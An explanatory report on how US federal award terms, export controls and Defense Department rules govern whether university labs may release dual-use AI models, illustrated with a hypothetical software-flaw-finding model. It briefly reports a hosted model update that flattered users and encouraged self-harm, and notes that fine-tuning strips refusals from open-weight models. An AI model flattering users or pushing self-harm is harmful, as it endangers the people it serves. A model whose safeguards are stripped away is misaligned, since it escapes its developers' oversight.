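# How federal research funding rules shape the release of dual-use AI from US universities

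## What a university can release, and who has a say

Dual-use AI means AI models or tools that have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm, for example in hacking or biology. Companies build most of the best-known examples, but university laboratories build them too. Contreras (2022), in *Academic Technology Transfer*, counts roughly 200 research universities in the United States, with combined research budgets above $70 billion a year. The federal government supplies much of that money, on terms that vary by award. Those terms, along with patent law, export controls and university policy, shape what a laboratory may do with a finished model. Congress and the agencies wrote most of these rules for machines, drugs and documents, and they are awkward to apply to a model, which is a file of numbers that anyone can copy.

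Software security is one example. From 2023 to 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. A team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities won. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. To prove that a flaw is real, such a system generates an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. It then writes a patch and checks that the same input no longer does any damage. An attacker could use the first step alone. Turning a crash into a working attack takes further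 work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may help malicious actors as well as defenders.

Evo 2, a biological AI model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, can predict what a mutation will do or generate new sequences. Its developers, who included researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, released its weights, code and training data (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Predicting the effects of mutations helps doctors understand disease, but the same ability applied to a human virus could help someone make the virus more dangerous. The developers therefore left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) out of the training data. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) point out in *The time window before biological AI spreads*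 that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

### The parts of a release

A finished model comes in several parts, and a laboratory can release some and keep others. A 2024 report by the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights, code, data and documentation as things that can each go out through different channels under different restrictions. For a university the list runs roughly as follows:

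- The paper explains the method and reports the results. A skilled group can work from it, but has to pay for its own training run.
- The code includes the programs that train the model and the programs that run it.
- The weights are the numbers the trained model has learned. Whoever has the file can run and alter the model.
- The training data lets others check what went into the model, or train another one.
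- Hosted access lets outsiders send queries to a model that stays on the laboratory's own servers. The laboratory can log what they ask, refuse some of them and switch the service off.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) groups the parts of an AI system by what they let an outsider do: use the model, analyse its risks or replicate it. The groups overlap, since a full set of training data is as useful to a critic looking for hazards as to a competitor trying to rebuild the model. Developers can set different terms for different parts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes weights and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, a gated download, a separate acceptable-use policy, and third-party datasets that users can fetch from the original providers.

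Releasing part of a system does not always give others its capability. All seven DARPA finalists published their code, but more than half a year later Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems largely unusable outside the teams that wrote them. The code depended on a contest cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down, and the winning system alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues then built a framework that runs such systems locally, moved the winning system onto it, and found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects, including three of high severity. A laboratory that relies on awkward engineering to limit misuse should expect someone to make the system easier to run, as these researchers did with good intentions.

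Weights differ from everything else on the list because the laboratory cannot take them back and they need little else to be useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, then went back to the previous version when outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had put the weights online, where people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misusers, but deletion does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

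The model's built-in refusals do not last long either. A user with the weights can retrain the model on a modest set of examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing, and Casper and colleagues note that people have already done this to thousands of open text models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as the Evo 2 developers did, works better in some fields. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) cites a similar loss of performance on viruses in ESM3, a protein model whose developers also excluded viral data. It is much less clear whether the method would work for a model that repairs software. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of skills so intertwined that filtering may not separate them.

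### Publish, license with conditions, or withhold

The laboratory's choices come down to three outcomes, and it can choose a different one for each part.

Publishing something means making it available to anyone, with no conditions on who may have it or pass it on. For most academic work, the case for publishing is strong. Other researchers can test a published model and find its faults, and groups without the money to train one can adapt it to their own needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that open weights spread power beyond a few countries and companies, and that the benefits depend on how much the developer shares besides the weights.

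Licensing with conditions means letting others use a university's work on set terms. The terms may be commercial, as when a company pays for exclusive rights to a patent. They may also restrict how the work is used. A Responsible AI License (RAIL), for example, allows copying and modification but forbids listed uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, as an example of a model with weights, data and code that anyone can download subject to restrictions on use. Hosted access for approved users is also a form of conditional licensing, and it gives the laboratory far more control than any licence on a downloaded file.

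Withholding means keeping part of a work private, perhaps for a time. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) builds on a fully open model and presents its methods publicly, but its code and data stay in a private repository for biosecurity reasons, with access on request and after review. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company first gave the model to about 50 partners and later to about 150 more organisations. According to Trump and colleagues, the first partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

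Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open weights, argues for widening access in stages as evidence comes in, from hosted access for a few users to monitored access for everyone and then possibly to open weights. Before releasing its own Inkling models, it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and compared them with open models already in circulation. It found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking. This test is sensible, and a university could run a smaller version. Its weakness is that it compares a new model only with those already released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk.

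### Who has a say

The first judgement about risk usually falls to the researchers themselves. In *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral proteins, the developers assessed their own work and thought the biosecurity risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Their reasoning is open to inspection, which is more than many papers offer, but it is still the developers' reasoning. Around them stand several other people with narrower powers:

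- The principal investigator, the faculty member who leads the project, decides what to submit, upload or keep back, within the award terms and university policy.
- Students who built the model can object to a paper that carries their names and may have rights as inventors or authors, but they seldom have a veto over the rest.
- The sponsored programs office, which negotiates and accepts awards for the university, can refuse a clause that restricts publication before the work starts.
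- The export control officer can require a government licence, or bar a foreign colleague from controlled code, before anyone shares it.
- The technology transfer office (TTO), which receives invention disclosures, decides on patents and grants licences, can ask for a delay while it files a patent and can set licence terms.
- The agency's program officer, who follows the science, can require progress reports and, under some awards, must approve key decisions.
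- The agency's contracting officer, or the equivalent official for a grant, can enforce the written terms, including any that require approval before publication.

These people get involved at different times. The sponsored programs office has most of its influence before anyone knows whether the model will work. The TTO may hear of the model only when the researchers file a disclosure, and it normally judges commercial potential. Contreras also stresses that universities firmly defend their right to publish when they deal with companies. His sample licence gives the company 30 days to review a manuscript and up to 60 more to protect an invention, but no power to suppress the paper. A sponsor with similarly limited influence can still affect a release. *SoK* (2026), a study of the DARPA contest, promises to release all its data and artifacts on acceptance, with "some subject to DARPA's timeline".

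Trump and colleagues doubt that the older forms of oversight still work for biological AI. A funder reads a proposal, a biosafety committee examines a protocol, a journal can halt a manuscript and an export officer can inspect a shipment, but a dangerous capability may be in a file of model weights that none of them reviews. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a newer, voluntary process in which developers of certain frontier models give the federal government access for up to 30 days before release, for cybersecurity testing.

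### Four kinds of award

How much say the agency has depends first on whether it provides the money through a procurement contract, a grant, or a cooperative agreement. Under the U.S. Code, an agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire goods or services for the government's direct benefit, and it may choose to use one in other individual cases. When the main purpose is to support a public aim, the agency uses a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work and a cooperative agreement if it does. OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, which is Energy Department guidance, explains that a federal employee's help in guiding or carrying out the research usually counts as substantial involvement, but normal oversight does not.

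The fourth form, the other transaction, is a negotiated agreement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes such agreements as generally exempt from the laws and regulations that govern the other three forms. The Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through them for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016, and GAO found that the figure had passed $18 billion by fiscal year 2024.

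A guide for research staff, Rutgers' *Federal Sponsored Program Agreement Types* (2026), sets out what a university can typically expect from each:

| Award | Main purpose | Sponsor's part in the work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Support a project that the investigator proposed | Minimal; annual reports | Unrestricted |
| Cooperative agreement | Support a project with federal participation | Substantial; sponsor approves key decisions | Sponsor may ask to be informed |
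| Procurement contract | Buy goods or services for the sponsor | Extensive; often monthly reports | Sponsor may require prior review and deletion of proprietary information |
| Other transaction | Research, development or prototypes on negotiated terms | Varies; often heavy | Review provisions possible; negotiable |

These are tendencies, and the signed document can differ from them. The rule for classified work is firmer. Such work requires a contract and cannot be funded by a grant, according to OSTI's comparison.

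### One model, three sources of money

Suppose a laboratory at an American university has trained a model that finds and repairs software flaws. The DARPA finalists show that such work is realistic. Two of the laboratory's doctoral students are foreign nationals. A paper is ready for the preprint server arXiv, the model's weights are ready to upload, and the university's technology transfer office has an invention disclosure dated 1 March 2026.

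Giving controlled technology or source code to any of the students who are foreign persons can count as an export, even inside the United States. The disclosure starts deadlines under the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 law that lets universities own inventions made with federal money. The paper and the weights could both be public by the end of the afternoon. The laboratory could still correct the paper after that, but it would have no way to recover the weights.

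The questions change with the source of funding. If the money came from a grant by the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, the investigator would expect to publish freely. The remaining question is whether anything in the award, or in the patent and export rules, prevents release of the weights. If the money came from a Defense Department contract with a clause requiring approval before publication, the questions are whether the clause covers the weights as well as the paper, and whether the two students can keep working with the code. The laboratory might also be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a university, company or nonprofit runs for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. In that case, the investigator may only be able to send the sponsor a request, with no authority to decide on release.

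## Reading the award: when funding requires, permits or bars release

Federal policy has favoured open publication of university research since September 1985, when the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, which is still in force, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research as well as industrial development, design and production. The results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

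Under the directive, if national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research at a university, the agency must classify it. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research except as U.S. statutes provide. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing for university counsel from the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes both rules and treats them as current policy, though under growing pressure.

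This protection has gaps. An agency can write restrictions on results into a contract, and if a university signs it, the work may no longer meet the definition of fundamental research. The exception for statutes allows export controls, which exempt fundamental research only if the researchers have accepted no such restrictions. Because the directive is an instruction to agencies, a researcher would probably struggle to enforce it in court.

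It is unclear how well the definition fits a trained model. A paper describing the flaw-finding model is plainly a result of research. The weights are a result too, and many university groups publish theirs, but a tool ready for a company to deploy starts to look like development. The directive predates the sharing of weights by decades and does not address trained models.

### How classification became the rule

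The policy grew partly out of a dispute about cryptography. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund his research. NSF told him that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, wanted to pay for the cryptographic part. Adleman refused, fearing that NSA money would lead to NSA review and perhaps classification. NSF eventually funded the work.

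The NSA also wanted to see cryptography papers before publication. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send manuscripts to the NSA, and the agency could request changes but not require them.

A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, then examined the wider question of Soviet access to American science. Its 1982 report, usually called the Corson report, found that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that open university research accounted for very little of it. The panel recommended leaving nearly all university research open and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. It also described a narrow grey area of fast-moving technologies with near-term military uses. For research in this area, a written agreement could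 bar nationals of certain countries from a project and give the agency 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript, though the university would still decide whether to publish.

NSDD-189 adopted the panel's preference for openness but not its grey area. Dual-use AI fits that grey area rather well, since the time from research to use is short and most of the work would be hard to justify classifying. In practice, agencies have recreated something like the grey area through contract clauses, often without the panel's assurance that the university makes the final decision.

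### Where to find the terms

Several layers of rules apply to each award. For grants, the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the statute that created the programme first, followed by federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the grant. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can be released should usually start with the grant terms, because agencies put the specific duties there.

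| Award | Documents to read | Terms that affect release |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Notice of award; agency's general conditions; funding notice; the data plan in the proposal | Duties to share results; any special condition |
| Cooperative agreement | The same, plus the statement of the agency's role | Any right to review results or approve the next phase |
| Procurement contract | Statement of work; special requirements (usually Section H); clauses (usually Section I); list of deliverables | Disclosure, safeguarding and distribution terms |
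| Other transaction | The negotiated articles | Articles on publication, disclosure and data |
| Subaward | The agreement with the lead organisation and the clauses it passes down | Who must approve, and through whom |

Contracts are the hardest awards to read, because a contracting officer can include a clause by listing only its number and title. A principal investigator may see "252.204-7000" among dozens of other clause numbers and never see the text. The sponsored programs office should know what the number means, and it is best to ask before the university signs.

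The laboratory's own proposal may also limit what it can withhold. NSF expects investigators to publish significant findings promptly and to share data and supporting materials within a reasonable time. It encourages but does not require them to share software. An investigator who promised in a data management plan to release "all code and models" has promised more than NSF's general policy requires, and may have to ask the program officer before withholding the weights.

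### The defence disclosure clause

The term most likely to stop a release is clause 252.204-7000, "Disclosure of Information", in the Defense Department's supplement to the general procurement rules (DFARS). Contracting officers use it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be unsuitable for the public. In its October 2016 wording, the clause works as follows:

1. The contractor may not release unclassified information about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. The medium makes no difference.
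2. The contractor may release information that was already public, or that the contracting officer has approved in writing.
3. The contractor may also release results without case-by-case approval if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research under NSDD-189. The agency must have negotiated the project's scope with the contractor and with whoever does the research, and the project must involve no covered defense information (roughly, unclassified information that the Pentagon requires contractors to safeguard).
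4. A request for approval must identify the specific information, the medium and the purpose. The contractor must submit it at least 10 business days before the proposed release.
5. The contractor must put a similar requirement in every subcontract. Subcontractors send their requests through the prime contractor, the company or university that holds the main contract.

The clause therefore reverses the default in NSDD-189, which leaves results open unless the government classifies them. Under the clause, the university cannot release results unless an official approves the release or has already accepted that the whole project is fundamental research. The contracting officer has no deadline for answering a request, and silence does not count as approval.

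The written determination is valuable to a university, and Defense Department policy supports asking for one. A department memorandum of 24 May 2010 treats research as fundamental if the basic research budget funds it, or if the applied research budget funds it and the work takes place on a university campus. It makes an exception for rare cases in which applied work is both likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing techniques unique and critical to defence, and subject to restrictions that the parties have recorded in the award. Most campus work on AI should qualify as fundamental under that test, but the contracting officer still has to put the determination in writing.

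Subcontracts cause more trouble. A defence company that wins a contract for a large system may hire a university laboratory for one research task. DARPA's funding announcements have allowed for the laboratory's part to be fundamental research even when the company's part is not. But the company holds the contract, and it may pass the clause down in its strictest form because that is simpler. The laboratory then depends on the company to request a determination or forward each manuscript, and a company with its own commercial plans for the model has little reason to do so quickly.

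### Controls on unclassified information

The safeguarding requirement in the disclosure clause comes from the federal system for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Executive Order 13556 created the category in 2010 to replace a confusing set of agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". The National Archives keeps a register of the types that qualify, which range from tax records to technical data with military uses. A university that holds CUI under a defence contract must limit who can see it and keep it on computers that meet a federal security standard.

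Controlled unclassified information (CUI) fits poorly with NSDD-189, which names classification as the means of control and makes an exception only for statutes. An agency can also base a CUI marking on a regulation or a government-wide policy. The Defense Department addresses this conflict by defining fundamental research to exclude any project that involves covered defense information. A fairly small decision about inputs can therefore change the status of everything a project produces.

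Suppose the sponsor of the flaw-finding model gives the laboratory a file of unpatched flaws in a military logistics system, marked as CUI, to use as training data. The project can no longer qualify for the fundamental-research route in the disclosure clause. A trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the laboratory would also need a written decision from the sponsor on whether the restriction applies to the weights. It would do better to train on public flaws instead and let the sponsor test the model on the sensitive ones in the sponsor's own facilities.

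### Reviews of the people on the project

Other federal controls focus on researchers and their foreign ties. The first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021 to protect government-funded research from misappropriation while keeping it open. The Biden administration then told agencies to collect more information from universities and to require research security programmes at many of them.

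The Defense Department adopted a policy on risk-based security reviews in 2023 and revised the accompanying decision matrix in 2025. After the department judges a proposal worth funding, reviewers check the senior people named in it for foreign funding, foreign affiliations and participation in foreign recruitment programmes. They also consult the Section 1286 list, which names foreign institutions and talent programmes that the Pentagon considers a problem. They can then clear the project, require changes or reject it. NSF also restricts people in malign foreign talent programmes and requires security training. In early 2026, the Pentagon's research office announced further security measures for fundamental research, according to Mayer Brown.

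These reviews do not give an agency power over a finished paper or model, but they can affect release indirectly. An agency may make an award conditional on removing a collaborator or adopting a security plan that limits access. NSDD-189 is relevant to such a plan, because a promise to restrict access to results may be a promise not to publish them. Mayer Brown warns that a growing number of award terms also increases a university's exposure under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

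Congress has considered going further. A draft amendment to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 would have required universities to track former researchers who had done Pentagon-funded work related to items under dual-use export controls. The amendment might well have covered work on a flaw-finding model. Congress left it out, but a separate bill introduced in September 2025 would bar federal funding for fundamental research conducted with any of a broad list of foreign institutions.

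### When the funder requires release

A funder can also require a laboratory to release its work. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required finalists to release their systems as open-source software. At least four of the seven finalist teams had university members, including Arizona State, Texas A&M, Northwestern and Georgia Tech.

DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes instead of ordinary research awards: $7 million for small businesses that entered, $14 million shared by the seven teams that reached the final, and $8.5 million for the top three. Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025 and received $4 million. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, received $3 million and $1.5 million respectively.

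At the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. A year later, they found 86% and patched 68%. Four teams' systems were already public when DARPA announced the winners. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, then added $1.4 million to help teams fit their systems into software that hospitals, utilities and other critical services use.

DARPA reasoned that defenders have more to gain. Volunteers with little money maintain much of the open-source code that critical services run on, and a free tool that repairs flaws is more useful to them than one they must license. This seems right for most of what the finalists built, but DARPA set the release rule for every team at once, before anyone knew how capable the systems would be. A team that came to think its system too dangerous to publish would have had to break the rules or negotiate an exception.

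The finalists also relied heavily on language models that companies hosted and controlled, so the release consisted mainly of code that directs those models and checks their work. If a funder applied the same rule to a laboratory that had trained its own model, the laboratory would have to publish the weights too, and could not recall them. A requirement for open-source release generally rules out a licence that forbids harmful uses, because the standard definition of open source does not allow restrictions on fields of use. Agencies that write such requirements for AI would do well to treat code and weights separately.

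### The grant rule proposed in May 2026

Grants and cooperative agreements follow the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules in Title 2, Part 200 of the Code of Federal Regulations. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and 41 other agencies proposed to rewrite these rules in OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The rewrite would not change the defence disclosure clause, which falls under the separate rules for procurement contracts.

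OMB had not finalised the rule by early December 2026. It had planned for the changes to take effect on 1 October, but a stopgap spending law signed on 2 September bars it from issuing this rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December (Section 157, as explained in Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The existing guidance, last amended in 2024, remains in force. *The Year-End Pile-Up*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, counts roughly 496,769 public comments and describes negotiations over extending the block. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule, which generally could not take effect for at least 30 days.

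The freeze does not determine the terms of a particular grant. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from a biologists' association, reports that NSF removed from its draft grant terms the provisions that were based only on OMB's proposal. Other agencies were still moving to add parts of the proposal to their own policies.

They may be able to do so because the Uniform Guidance binds agencies, which then apply it to universities through their own regulations and award terms. OMB wants its text to have the force of regulation and later amendments to apply across the government automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) questions whether OMB has that power, since the statute OMB relies on concerns direction of the executive branch and does not expressly cover anyone outside it. The analysis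 also shows that agencies have not always waited for formal rules. NSF has never amended the regulation that adopted the original guidance, yet its grant conditions have included OMB's broader termination power since at least November 2020.

Under the proposal, senior political appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it. They would have to use their own judgement and treat peer review as advisory. Awards would have to advance the President's priorities where applicable, and could not support initiatives that "compromise public safety", a phrase OMB does not define. An appointee could cite that phrase to reject a proposal for a flaw-finding model, or approve the same proposal as a security priority. Ropes & Gray's *OMB Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), a law firm's guide for universities, objects that appointees would not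 have to document how they reached their decisions. The review would also come too early to serve as a check on dangerous releases, because nobody would yet have built the model or measured what it could do.

Agencies would also gain broader power to terminate grants. An agency can already end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The new wording would let it end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its interest, based on the priorities at the time. The agency would have to give the university a short statement of reasons, but one statement could cover a whole class of awards. It would have to hear an objection only if it was ending the grant for noncompliance. It could also suspend work for up to 90 days. OMB compares the termination power to the government's long-standing power to end contracts for convenience, but Ropes & Gray point out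 that contractors have cost protections that grant recipients would lack.

An agency cannot suppress results by terminating a grant, because the laboratory still has its paper and its weights, but the prospect of termination could make the laboratory cautious. An investigator with three years left on an award, and students who depend on it, has reason to avoid a release that the agency would dislike. Ropes & Gray expect the vague standard to deter legitimate but politically sensitive research, and it could deter publishing in the same way.

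The OMB proposal would change who pays for publication. Current rules allow awards to cover journal charges. Cobb (2026), in *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grant Administration*, describes a broad ban on this, with exceptions case by case or where a statute requires them. NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, from an association of private colleges, describes an exception for costs that the grant requires and the agency has approved in advance. Neither version would affect preprints or model weights uploaded to a public hosting site, since posting them normally costs the laboratory nothing. According to Cobb, the award would also have to expressly authorise conference costs, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Laboratories would probably release about as much as before, but with less peer review.

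The restrictions on foreign collaboration could affect AI laboratories more. Universities could not spend federal money on the direct or indirect costs of collaborating with a "covered" foreign country or entity unless a statute or the agency head allowed it. Covered countries include those that federal law designates as foreign adversaries. Ropes & Gray notes that OMB does not define "collaboration", so a university could not tell whether co-authorship or sharing data would count. Employing a foreign student is not obviously collaboration with a foreign entity, but employing one who keeps a post at a military-linked institute might be. Even for friendly countries, agencies would have to find that the foreign part of a research project is justified and in the national interest. A grant-funded team like the winner of DARPA's contest, which included two South Korean universities, would need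 that finding.

A smaller change would require agencies to label each scientific award, in its terms, as basic research, applied research or experimental development. NSDD-189 protects basic and applied research, so an agency that labelled a grant for the flaw-finding model "experimental development" could readily argue that the directive did not apply, even though the laboratory's work was the same.

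The proposal would not require grant recipients to seek approval before publishing. It would also keep the existing rule that an agency can restrict public access to a recipient's records only in narrow cases, such as when the records would have been exempt from disclosure or counted as CUI if they had belonged to the agency.

### The flaw-finding model under different awards

If an NSF grant paid for the model, the laboratory can post the paper and upload the weights without asking NSF, unless its award contains an unusual condition. The funding terms favor release, but NSF's general policy lets investigators withhold weights they decide are too risky to publish, subject to whatever they promised in the data management plan. A cooperative agreement would also require the program officer's approval at set points, and the laboratory would have to check whether release is one of them.

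If the money came from a Defense Department contract with the disclosure clause and no written determination, both the paper and the weights need approval. The clause covers unclassified information in any medium, which is broad enough to include a file of weights. A request made on Monday 2 March 2026, the day after the date on the invention disclosure, could propose release no earlier than 16 March, and the contracting officer might take longer or refuse. The request should list the weights separately from the paper, because approval covers only what the laboratory has identified and an official who sees only the manuscript has not considered what others could do with the model.

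The clause restricts releases outside the university, so it does not by itself remove the two foreign students, who work inside it, from the project. But by accepting the clause without a determination, the university has probably given up the claim that this is fundamental research, so the export control officer needs to check the code before the students continue with it.

With a written determination in place, the laboratory could decide for itself whether to release the paper and the weights, provided both fall within the negotiated scope. If the scope mentions only "algorithms and evaluation results", the parties could disagree about whether it covers the weights. Adding "trained models" before signing would avoid that dispute. An other transaction agreement could contain any of these arrangements.

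If the laboratory is a subcontractor, its release request goes first to the prime contractor. That company may resist because it wants the weights for a product or doesn't want to trouble its government customer. In that case, the investigator has to persuade a company lawyer before any government official has looked at the model.

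## Laboratories that universities run for the government

Some universities run laboratories for a federal agency. The agency's influence over release there comes from this ongoing relationship as well as from the terms of individual awards. Most of these laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, which develops defence technology, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which helps the Pentagon build and secure software. The University of Chicago runs Argonne National Laboratory for the Energy Department through a company, UChicago Argonne, LLC.

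The rules for FFRDCs are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general procurement rules. Section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, describes such a centre as meeting a long-term research need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as effectively. A plainer rewrite, the *FAR Overhaul*, keeps most of the substance. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* told defence contracting officers to use the rewrite from 1 February 2026. (The Department of War is the Defense Department's newer name.) Its main terms are:

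- The sponsor and the centre sign an agreement for up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre.
- The centre gets special access to government staff, facilities and data, including suppliers' proprietary information.
- The centre must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor and stay free of conflicts of interest.
- The centre may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies, and it generally may not bid against them for federal contracts.

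The limit on competition does not apply to the parent university, so MIT's campus departments can bid for work that Lincoln Laboratory cannot. As an exception, the Department of War also lets Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI respond to solicitations for programmes that promote research or technology transfer.

If a laboratory uses its special access to train a model on a supplier's confidential code, it has to consider what releasing the weights might reveal about that code. The renewal review also gives a laboratory that depends on one sponsor good reason to respect that sponsor's wishes, even where no clause requires it.

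The Defense Department created a similar arrangement, the university affiliated research center (UARC), in the 1990s. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is the largest. The department gives UARCs long-term, noncompetitive contracts to maintain research or engineering capabilities it considers essential. Part 35's FFRDC rules do not apply to UARCs, which are generally freer to compete for other work. The difference has little effect on release, because the department's rules on distributing technical information apply to both UARCs and FFRDCs.

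### Distribution statements

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5230.24, *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), requires a marking on all new technical information from defence-funded research programmes, including software and data sets. Anyone who holds the information can see from the marking who else may receive it.

| Statement | Who may receive the item |
|---|---|
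| A | Anyone |
| B | Federal executive agencies |
| C | Federal executive agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its U.S. contractors and grantees |
| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only those whom the controlling office approves |

The letters are not in strict order of secrecy, since C allows release to contractors and B does not. The "controlling office", normally the part of the department that sponsored the work, chooses the statement. It must give a reason for B to E from a set list, such as export control, proprietary business information or operations security.

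The instruction does not mention model weights. Its definition of software includes source code, algorithms and related material needed to recreate a program, but excludes databases. Weights could arguably count as either software or data, but a laboratory would gain little by calling them data, because the instruction also covers data sets and other technical data.

For an AI tool built at a defence FFRDC, the path to public release looks roughly like this:

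1. The staff separate the paper, code, weights and test results. The instruction encourages this for restricted material, because the most restrictive marking on any part otherwise governs the whole document.
2. The laboratory checks who owns the material and whether it contains a supplier's or sponsor's information, then sends the package to the sponsor.
3. The controlling office considers classification, export controls, the government's rights in the material and any plan for protecting the programme.
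4. A security and policy review follows under a companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019). The Pentagon's prepublication office can do this, or the department can delegate it to a lower level that is competent to judge the material.
5. If the reviewers approve, the item receives the marking "Distribution Statement A. Approved for public release: distribution is unlimited." They cannot use this statement for classified or export-controlled technical information.
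6. The university adds a copyright licence. Statement A settles who may have the item but does not give them permission to copy or alter it.

Fundamental research is exempt from the prepublication review, but the exemption is narrower for an FFRDC than for a campus. The Department of Defense applies the test from its 2010 memorandum, so applied research counts as fundamental only if it takes place on a university campus. Lincoln Laboratory's main site is at an Air Force base in Lexington, Massachusetts, so its applied work is probably not exempt.

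The SEI and Lincoln Laboratory have both released machine-learning tools in public code repositories. The SEI's Juneberry, which automates the training and comparison of machine-learning models, carries Statement A, a Carnegie Mellon copyright notice and a permissive BSD-style licence. Lincoln Laboratory's hydra-zen, a library for configuring machine-learning experiments, carries Statement A and the MIT licence. Neither licence forbids harmful uses. The SEI has also released Redemption, which repairs C and C++ code that other programs have flagged as faulty, with Statement A and a permissive licence. Redemption does not use a trained model, but its release shows that a defence FFRDC can get approval to publish a tool for repairing software.

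Finding flaws is more sensitive. Suppose the SEI had built the flaw-finding model and tested it on an electricity company's control software. The test results would fall under "vulnerability information", a category for unpublished details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the controlling office could restrict them. It is less clear what the office should do with the weights, which contain no list of flaws but help anyone who runs the model to make one. The "critical technology" category might apply, but it covers only export-controlled information. None of the 14 categories is for an unclassified, uncontrolled tool that criminals would find useful. A worried official could probably make one fit, or delay, but would have no direct way to record that concern using the list.

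### Where the laboratory meets the campus

The Air Force and MIT set up an AI Accelerator in 2019, which the Air Force planned to fund at about $15 million a year. Its teams include campus researchers, Lincoln Laboratory staff and Air Force personnel. The campus and the laboratory work under different awards. Campus papers acknowledge a cooperative agreement, while the laboratory's publications usually acknowledge its Air Force contract.

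Much of the campus output looks like ordinary academic work. *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (2022), by Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, describes a compact type of network suited to data that arrive over time. They published it as an open-access article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. The acknowledgement used in such papers lets the government reproduce and distribute copies for its own purposes, regardless of any copyright notice, and does not restrict anyone else.

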